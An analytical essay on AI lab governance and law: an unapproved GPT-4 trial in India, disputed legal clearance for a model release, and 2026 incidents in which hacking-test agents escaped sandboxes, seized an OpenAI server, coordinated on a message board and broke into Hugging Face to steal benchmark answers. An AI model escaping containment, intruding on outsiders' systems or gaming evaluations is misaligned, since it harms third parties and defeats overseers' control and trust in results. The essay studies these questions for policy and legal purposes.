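### The trial in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, made the India test public in June 2024 in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. He said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling out the new version more widely.

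Much of this is second-hand, since Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him. He was also organising a campaign for stronger whistleblower protections. But he had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, at the risk of losing shares worth about $1.7 million. That is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong about the details. Strikingly, OpenAI's employees were apparently guessing which model their partner was using.

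Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw initially denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it.

Microsoft then changed its position. By August, Warren and Trahan referred to the company's admission that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval. If they described the admission accurately, Microsoft has conceded the two central points, which model it used and that the model had not yet been approved. The admission does not cover Kokotajlo's claim that the board failed to act once it knew.

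If Shaw made the denial in good faith, Microsoft could not readily find out, a year and a half later, which model it had made available to the public. With a receipt of the kind now proposed for outside evaluations, it could have found out in minutes.

He referred to a predecessor of the joint board, but Microsoft had dated the board's processes to 2021, so some form of review existed when the India trial took place. The process may simply be older than the board's name. But if the companies reorganised it between 2021 and the trial, staff in 2022 might have been unsure whose approval they needed.

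### A test on the public

The users in Microsoft's India test included ordinary people who came across the chatbot and complained about it on a Microsoft support forum, so the test was not limited to employees or volunteers who knew what they were trying out. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates this public testing to November 2022, about three months before Microsoft announced the new Bing.

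Semafor found a post by a user who said the chatbot had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know what the complaint was about and asked whether it was a Bing issue.

Nobody has publicly established which model wrote those replies. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models", so some of the complaints may concern a system unrelated to GPT-4. The statement described how the tests began and did not specify what Microsoft was running there two years later.

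Microsoft seems to have missed much of what it could have learned from its test in India. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of its web services, wrote in February 2023 that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" of this type. He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. By then, as Fortune (2023) recounts, the chatbot had told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape its search engine. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns, because the problems tended to occur in long ones. If the complaints from India had reached the right people, the company might have set that limit before the launch.

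There is a reasonable argument for testing on the public. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". Users do things that testers don't anticipate, and a trial in one country exposes fewer people than a worldwide launch. Microsoft lists gradual release among the ways it managed Bing Chat's risks.

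Although the release was small, the people who received it were both the subjects of the test and the people most likely to suffer if it went badly. The harm reported so far was slight, mostly rudeness, but Microsoft could not have been sure of that in advance. An independent check on a new model is most useful before the public first uses it.

Whether the board had to approve also depends on whether the episode is called a test or a deployment. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls it a "deployment" of GPT-4, the word used in the board's remit. An engineer who thought of it as a test might have believed in good faith that board approval came later. A rule requiring approval before anyone outside the two companies could use the model would have made this misunderstanding much less likely.

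TechCrunch also reports that the India episode was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023. Another was Altman's account of what the joint safety body had approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey relied on insiders, and there may be an innocent explanation, such as a misunderstanding about which enhancements the body had considered together. Either way, the directors could have avoided the problem by asking to see the approvals.

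### What the lawyers are supposed to have said

The second episode came up under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now has a competing AI company, accused them of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. The court watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

Murati testified that Altman had lied to her about the safety standards for a new AI model, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026). He had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. A lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth when he said this, and she answered "no", as quoted in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*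 (Dupré, 2026).

Coverage of her testimony describes the model only as new. Accounts of the dispute usually identify it as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

Murati had checked Altman's statement with Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026) quotes her as saying that what Kwon said and what Altman said were "not the same thing".

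A jury hearing this quotation would not know exactly what Kwon told Murati. He could have said that the model did need a review, that his department had never considered the question, or that it had given advice with a condition that Altman left out. The first answer would make Altman's statement plainly wrong, while the third would leave open the possibility that he had carelessly summarized real advice. Murati evidently thought Altman had been untruthful, and she was in a better position to judge than anyone outside the company.

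### Altman's side

Altman's defenders have mostly responded to the general charge that he neglected safety or could not be trusted. After his dismissal and return, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events. In 2024, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, wrote that the firm had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated Mr. Altman's replacement", as quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

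That finding is about whether Altman had to leave, so a director could accept it and still believe that he had misreported legal advice on one occasion.

At the trial, OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman testified, and Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati and other former colleagues to challenge Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury rejected the lawsuit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The case was about OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit company, so the verdict does not settle the dispute over legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo.

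Murati now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she is not a disinterested witness. But she testified under penalty of perjury, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, despite her complaint that he told different people opposite things. That makes it less likely that she invented the story to get rid of him.

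There is also a plausible argument that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a full review. The joint board had already reviewed GPT-4, and a company could reasonably treat a cheaper version of an approved model as an update. Whether this was right would depend on the agreed thresholds and the new model's performance. Altman may have heard a lawyer make a version of this argument and taken it as a decision.

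### Why a signed clearance is better

Murati sensibly went to the person whose advice Altman had cited. But this worked only because she was senior enough to question the general counsel and doubtful enough to do so. A more junior manager who heard from the chief executive that the lawyers had approved something would probably have gone ahead without checking.

An oral report of legal clearance is almost impossible to check afterwards. The listener doesn't know which lawyer gave the advice, what that lawyer knew about the model, or whether the advice was firm. If the lawyer remembers the conversation differently, there is no record to settle the disagreement. The jury heard Murati's account about two and a half years after the release of GPT-4 Turbo, if that was the model, and no signed clearance has come to light to confirm or refute it.

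The general counsel could instead have sent a short note saying that the new model was a faster version of one the board had already approved, and that under the thresholds agreed with Microsoft it needed no new review as long as tests showed no significant increase in capability. Murati could then have asked her staff whether anyone had run those tests, and checked whether the note covered the version the company was about to release or an earlier one. If the reasoning had turned out to be wrong, everyone would have known who had approved it and on what information.

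The note could be a short, informal email, but it should come directly from the lawyer, because a summary written by the person who wants the release has much the same weakness as an oral report. It should go to the executive who asked and to the safety board, which was Microsoft's as much as OpenAI's. Otherwise, the board and Microsoft might never learn that someone had decided to bypass the board.

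Signed legal advice can still be wrong. Lawyers can misread a rule or give in to pressure from a chief executive, and they rely on engineers to tell them whether a model is above a threshold. A written clearance should therefore identify who supplied the technical facts.

Written approval would have helped in India too, if Microsoft's engineers had needed to show it before connecting the model to Bing, much as OpenAI's Control Room now requires for research jobs. In 2022, Microsoft could apparently start the trial without showing anyone that the board had agreed, and the board found out about the trial from the complaints.

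## Computer misuse law and written permission for attack tests

In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's lawyers had to decide only whether an internal rule applied. A lawyer who reviews a hacking test also has to consider criminal law, because breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in the United States, Britain and most other countries. The lawyer needs to know which computers the model could reach, who owns them, and whether the owners have agreed to the test. If the model might reach anyone else's computers, the lawyer should also ask how much the company knows about that risk, because the legal arguments over the 2026 incidents depend largely on what the companies knew.

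### The American anti-hacking statute

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which creates criminal offences and lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond what the authorisation allowed, and obtained information from it. The plaintiff must also show at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

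Suppose a model under test escapes its sandbox and copies files from a stranger's server. Most elements of the offence would be easy to prove. Nearly any computer connected to the internet counts as protected, and the model obtained information. The cost of investigating the break-in counts as a loss and would soon exceed $5,000. The stranger didn't know about the test, so could not have authorised it. It would be harder to prove that the company itself "accessed" the server, and that it did so intentionally.

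Section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA also covers recklessness. In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish of the law firm Ballard Spahr argue that a company could fall under this provision by running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards deliberately disabled and some connection to the internet. A prosecutor could call this reckless disregard of a known risk.

The provision applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Recklessness is enough only for the damage. A company's test design may well be reckless, but a prosecutor who proved that would still have to prove that the company intended the access.

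An attack test also does not always cause damage, which the CFAA defines as impairment of the integrity or availability of data or systems. Copying a file, for example, leaves the original intact. An agent that plants malicious files or takes control of a server probably does cause damage.

### Whether the company intended the access

Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in support. One is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers. Morris had not meant to cause damage, and the program spread without further direction from him. Schneier makes the same comparison when he asks why nobody has charged OpenAI, calling the Morris worm "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

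Although the comparison works well for damage, it is a poor one for access. The court held that prosecutors had to prove only that Morris intended the access, and he clearly did, because he wrote the worm to get into computers he had no permission to use. A student who built a worm for a sealed laboratory network and lost control of it through a faulty connection would be a closer parallel, and would have been much harder to convict.

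*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) has a similar limit. The court decided only that the case could proceed, finding that a car owner had adequately alleged intent when Porsche's remote software update caused damage the company had not intended. Porsche had chosen to send the update to those cars, but as far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI chose to send an agent to Hugging Face.

The deliberate removal of safeguards doesn't fill this gap. It shows the company wanted the model to attack something, but the assigned targets were programs it was entitled to attack. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to claim the companies meant this to happen. He adds that even if an agent acts intentionally, it would be hard to attribute that intention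 to the company.

A prosecutor might instead try to prove wilful blindness. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains that courts may treat people as knowing a fact if they consciously avoided confirming it. In the leading case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that the person believe the fact to be highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, and said that recklessness was not enough. The on-call staff who advised letting OpenAI's run continue on 27 June would meet this test only if they thought the models were probably already in outsiders' systems and deliberately avoided finding out, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests this.

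Alston & Bird considers liability clearest when a user tells an agent to hack someone, and hardest to prove when an agent leaves a defined environment in a way nobody anticipated. Broad or vague instructions fall in between, and a court might ask whether the break-in was a foreseeable result. A hazardous test has features of all three, because the company orders an attack, leaves the method open and expects the model to stay in the sandbox.

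The law firm adds that its view of the hardest case assumes there were no similar earlier incidents, and that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis. Because every company that tests hacking ability has known about such incidents since July 2026, the next one to lose control of a test in the same way will find it much harder to argue that it was unforeseeable.

It can also be hard to establish what a company knows when its employees know different things, as they did about the agents' message board at OpenAI. American courts disagree about whether they may combine what several employees knew or must find one employee who knew enough.

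A company that launches tens of thousands of test runs may know that at least one will probably go wrong, but knowing this is not the same as intending it. Similarly, the law doesn't treat injuries on a skyscraper project as intentional just because the builder knew that some workers would probably get hurt. The legal question is whether the builder took proper care.

### Rulings and prosecutions since August

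When Cohen and colleagues published their alert on 3 August 2026, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. The next day, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled on the related question of access in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon told the company to keep its AI products off the site, and a lower court ordered it to comply, but an appeals court lifted that order. The appeals court reasoned that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that it was the user who had accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

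Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the result depended on how Perplexity had built the product. The user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon. In a hazardous test, the company's own staff normally start the run, so there is no separate user. If a tool cannot itself access anything, the access presumably belongs to its user, which would be the company. This is less clear when an outside partner runs the test, as Irregular did, because both organisations could be said to be using the model.

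So the ruling probably makes it easier to show that a testing company accessed a stranger's system, but it does little to help prove intent, because Perplexity's users wanted the assistant to visit Amazon, whereas the testers did not want their models to visit Hugging Face. The court also decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win and left open how the law treats more autonomous agents. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether a company violates the CFAA when a model escapes from a test and breaks into a stranger's system.

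Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcement of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. As Alston & Bird notes, the order does not expand the scope of the CFAA, so it affects only which cases prosecutors are likely to take up. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they say that companies may now face exposure that did not exist a few months earlier.

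The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". None of the tests disclosed in 2026 fits that description. Michael Zweiback, a former head of a cybercrime section for federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, takes a tougher view. He told the Associated Press that prosecutors have statutes they can use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and that if an agent causes substantial damage, they will have to consider making an example of the company. By late September the FBI had not announced any investigation.

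### Civil claims

Civil claims are a more immediate risk for the companies. Hugging Face has indicated that it won't take legal action, but on 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's computer crime statute. The statute covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also relies on a state law, in force since January, which bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

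The word "causes" helps LASST, because OpenAI's staff started the runs that led to the break-in. The law on autonomous AI may help less than it seems to. It stops OpenAI from blaming the model, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI can deny that without using this defence. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST says that, to its knowledge, no autonomous agent has hacked it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST instead claims a right to sue under California's unfair competition law.

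California's attorney general has avoided the question of intentional access. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

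KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but the argument is risky for later cases because labs that have already identified the problem cannot easily claim that the next incident surprised them.

Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. If a court agreed, someone outside the company would have a veto, which none of the published safety frameworks provides for individual tests.

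A business whose systems a model had damaged would most naturally sue for negligence. It would have to show that the AI company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused it a loss. It would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares the AI company to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could.

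A court would ask what a careful tester would have done, and since October it has been able to consult practices published by NIST and other US agencies. But American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, and a break-in that takes the victim a week to investigate but destroys nothing may cause only that kind of loss.

### Strict liability

Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School proposes a stricter rule in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). Porcaro compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris in unexpected directions however careful everyone is. American law calls such activities ultrahazardous and makes whoever carries them out pay for the harm, whatever precautions they took. If this rule applied to advanced AI, judges would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes so quickly.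 Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the rule to physical harm rather than to data theft or financial loss.

The OpenAI case looks more like ordinary negligence than an example of the need for strict liability, which is meant for dangers that remain after everyone has taken care. OpenAI had left out precautions, such as live monitoring, that it adopted within weeks. Porcaro calls the case "a perfect example" because the company tested an advanced model with few safeguards, but his argument would be stronger if a model escaped from a test that had all of these protections.

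If strict liability applied only to hazardous tests, companies would have a financial reason to run fewer of them and release models they understood less well. Porcaro avoids this by applying strict liability to the use of models too.

### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

British criminal law may have a gap similar to the American one. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access. The firm asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that could cause real-world cyber harm. Section 3 covers recklessness, but only about the effects of an act the person knows is unauthorised.

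This matters for tests in Britain as well, since AISI's agents went out of scope on the live internet in July.

The government announced in May 2026 that it would reform the Computer Misuse Act through a National Security Bill. The reform aims to give the police more powers and make security professionals' work easier, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. It could protect more testers without making reckless testing an offence.

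Portugal already protects people who break into systems in good faith. According to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), they must act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately, avoid harmful actions such as installing malware, and delete any data they obtained within ten days of the problem being fixed. A model that breaks into a company to steal benchmark answers would fail the first condition because it isn't acting only to find vulnerabilities. A British defence modelled on Portugal's would therefore be little use to an AI company whose model broke into outside systems during a test.

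### Permission in human penetration testing

Companies have long paid people to attack their systems, a service known as penetration testing. Much of what these testers do would be a crime without the owner's permission, so they get it in writing.

NIST set out how to do this in 2008 in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, usually known as SP 800-115. Before the test, the client and the testers agree on rules of engagement, which authorise the testers to carry out defined activities without asking again. NIST's template includes:

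- the systems and networks that the testers may attack, and any that they must leave alone
- the techniques that they may and may not use
- the schedule, the locations, and the people to contact on each side
- how to handle incidents, including when to halt the test and how to resume it
- how to store and destroy the data that the testers collect
- signatures from the people responsible

The guide also recommends involving lawyers before the test. The guide is a useful model for AI companies, which have said little publicly about who settled these points for the tests that went wrong in 2026.

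A signed authorisation doesn't prevent every dispute. Iowa's court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its security, including the physical security of courthouses. One night in September 2019, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, got into the Dallas County courthouse and set off an alarm. They showed the responding deputies a letter of authorisation, and the deputies called state officials named in it and seemed satisfied. Then the sheriff arrived and arrested both men, on the ground that the building belonged to the county and the state had no right to authorise a break-in there.

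Coalfire and the court administration later acknowledged that they had interpreted the scope differently, and the administration said it had not expected anyone to force their way into a building. Prosecutors charged the men with burglary, reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped it in January 2020. The men sued, and in January 2026, more than six years after their night in jail, the county agreed to pay them $600,000. Calling the county before the test would probably have prevented the arrests.

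The sheriff's objection shows why a client's permission cannot cover third parties' systems. A client can give testers only the rights it has itself, so if they find a password that opens a supplier's system, the client cannot allow them to use it. The contract may say that the client will pay if a supplier sues, but this doesn't make the access lawful.

In the same way, OpenAI could authorise an attack on its own sandbox but not on Hugging Face. AISI had the developers' permission to switch off their filters, but that permission did not cover the open-source project that Mythos 5 attacked. At Irregular, fictional targets shared names with real companies. Listing the targets by network address and confirming who owned each one would have been the equivalent of calling the county.

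A written scope also has less effect on a model than on a person. Human testers know they can go to prison for exceeding their scope. A model has no comparable reason to stop, so the company must also enforce the scope with network controls. The document still helps the company legally because it is evidence that nobody intended the model to go outside the scope.

### The approval file

Cohen and colleagues advise in-house lawyers to consider documenting every decision about safeguards before the company makes it. For a test with reduced safeguards, the file should contain the risk assessment, the containment measures the company relied on, and the names of the people who approved the decision. Alston & Bird suggests also keeping the prompts, the agents' permissions, the activity logs and the security alerts.

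An executive might object that such a file also proves the company knew the risk, so it might seem safer to write nothing down. Alston & Bird itself notes that these records may show "what risks were known". Investigators may also ask for them. The Straits Times' *US state probes OpenAI over rogue AI hack* reports that Alabama's attorney general ordered OpenAI to hand over internal records and identify every employee involved in the July testing.

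For most companies this would be a mistake, because they can no longer credibly deny knowing the risk. The ExploitGym paper and the 2026 disclosures are public, and employees leave emails and chat messages whether or not anyone keeps a file. A plaintiff could prove knowledge from these sources alone.

The file can also show a court that the company identified the risk, reduced it, and had a responsible person accept what remained. Cohen and colleagues argue that a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness, which is plausible because recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk. Without a file, the company has to rely on its employees' memories, and a policy of writing nothing down could itself look like wilful blindness. Under strict liability, though, even an excellent file would not be a defence.

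The objection is right about bad files. Suppose OpenAI had kept a file on its 7 July restart of cyber evaluations. It might have recorded that agents had taken over the package server, that engineers had since fixed the flaw, and that three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed. This would have shown some care, although a plaintiff would have asked why nobody was monitoring the models. If the file had instead recorded that the models would probably find another way out, and an executive had approved the restart anyway, it would have been damning. A lawyer who reads such an entry should advise the company to stop the test rather than delete the entry.

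The section on containment needs care because an approver may rely on it without being able to check it. It should record who tested the connection, when, and with what result. The company should complete the file before the run begins, since a risk assessment written after a break-in is poor evidence that anyone took care beforehand.

Legal privilege may protect parts of the file that contain lawyers' advice, but a company that wants to use the file in its defence will generally have to show it to the other side.

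## Reporting and record-keeping laws, and their exceptions for evaluations

The kind of approval file that Cohen and colleagues recommend is mostly voluntary. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring companies that develop the most advanced AI models to publish safety policies, summarise their risk assessments and report some incidents. But these laws require few records of individual tests, and some of their duties don't apply if the company's activity counts as an evaluation.

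### What is in force

The first of the state laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in an amended version that the state adopted on 27 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The governor of Illinois signed the third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This was about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but companies have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor.

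According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share one template. All apply to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the paperwork is required only of large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, but every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents.

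A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta declined.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU (Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
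| Written account of tests | Published summaries of risk assessments, due at release | As California | As California, plus a yearly audit report | Detailed description of evaluations and results |
| How long the company keeps it | Five years, for text redacted from published documents | As California | As California; audit reports for as long as the model is deployed plus five years | Ten years after release |
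| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives unpublished material | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Models used only inside the company | Incident reports, and regular summaries of any risk assessment | As California | As California | Probably exempt if the model never goes on sale |

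### What a company has to keep

A developer that releases a model in California must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must then keep the unredacted text for five years.

The retention duty offers limited protection because it covers only what a company redacts from a document it publishes. If the company leaves a fact out of a summary, it has not redacted anything, so the duty does not apply. Most records of a hazardous test, such as transcripts, the prompt, network settings and emails approving the run, fall outside the rule.

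A company's own framework could fill the gap, because the state laws require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework required signed approval for any test with reduced safeguards, getting that approval would become a legal duty. In New York and Illinois, a first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. The legal duty would be good for outsiders, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the rule in an internal manual.

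The bill that New York's legislature first passed had much stricter record-keeping requirements. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results used in their risk assessments, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Developers would have had to keep this information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

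The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) removed that duty. It repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on California's, which requires only that companies keep redacted text for five years.

The lost duty would have been useful for hazardous tests, because nobody can replicate a hacking test without knowing which model the testers used, which filters they had switched off, what prompt they gave it and what the sandbox was connected to. After the Irregular incidents, people proposed "receipts" containing much the same information.

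However, the duty applied only "as and when reasonably possible", and only to assessments that the law or the company's own protocol required before deployment. A research prototype might therefore not have been covered. The duty also did not require a record of who approved a test.

The amendment will also require large developers in New York to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California already requires these summaries, and Illinois will too. The state might learn from a summary that a company tests its unreleased models for hacking ability, but the summary need not describe any particular test.

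Illinois has the strongest check, a yearly audit required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The auditor must be a third party with no financial interest in the company. It can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, and must assess the company's internal controls and whether the responsible senior staff have real power. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The requirement was apparently not very controversial, since the bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

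An auditor could ask whether the executive named in the framework has ever refused anything. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and, as the law requires, with its own framework. If the framework contains no procedure for approving tests, the auditor can't check whether the company followed one.

### Who may read the reports

The public will see very little of what companies send to the states. All three laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. New York and Illinois will publish yearly reports of anonymised, combined incident information, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

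In California, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Illinois has a similar rule. Both states restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know, whereas New York also lets its office share internal-use summaries with other government bodies.

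New York's approach seems better here, because tests of unreleased models matter most to people who work on national security, and few of them work in a state emergency office. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, Institute for Law & AI, 2026) calls the restrictions on sharing "confusing" because they could keep important findings within a state agency.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

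The three states define a critical safety incident identically, as any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

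A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

The first three categories require actual harm, so a break-in that physically hurts nobody and costs far less than $1 billion does not qualify under them, even if the developer plainly lost control. The losses of control that California's attorney general alleges against OpenAI would count under the third category only if they had caused death or bodily injury.

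Arnold and Llerena object that the threshold is too high for a basic, low-cost reporting duty. The government is unlikely to need a report to learn about an incident that has killed 50 people.

### Does the Hugging Face break-in qualify?

That leaves the fourth category. In July, when OpenAI had published little more than a summary, Arnold and Llerena compared the break-in with each element of that category and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

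They were unsure whether the deception element was met. The models had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and it was not clear whether they had tried to hide this.

OpenAI's August report added evidence both for and against deception. The agents coordinated through the message board, but they also often wrote openly about what they were doing. Exploiting a flaw in a server subverts the developer's controls, but it isn't deception in the ordinary sense, any more than picking a lock is. A regulator could reasonably decide the deception element either way.

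The evaluation exception probably does not help OpenAI. The models were in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit attacks on the assigned programs. Arnold and Llerena conclude that it was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. It was also not designed to elicit the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own network.

They considered the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Greater hacking ability increases the potential consequences of a model's actions, but so do most improvements in AI. An incident with limited costs and no injuries is also far less severe than one with mass casualties.

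This is a fair reading, but the case for reporting is stronger than it implies. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The break-in involved both, though not on the scale the definition requires. The company is the first to judge whether an incident "demonstrates" a greater risk of something much larger.

The fourth category covers what a model does to its developer, even if no one else is harmed, so it may also apply to an earlier event. On 5 July, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over one of the company's own servers. If that takeover was a critical safety incident, California's 15-day reporting deadline was 20 July. Under New York's 72-hour rule, which was not yet in force, the deadline would have been 8 July.

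Before filing an early report, or deciding not to, somebody at OpenAI would have had to ask whether the agents had deceived the company. Leaders who did not know about the message board might then have learned of it. The report would not in itself have stopped the agents, but a short deadline can help a company by prompting such questions, even if the state does nothing with the report.

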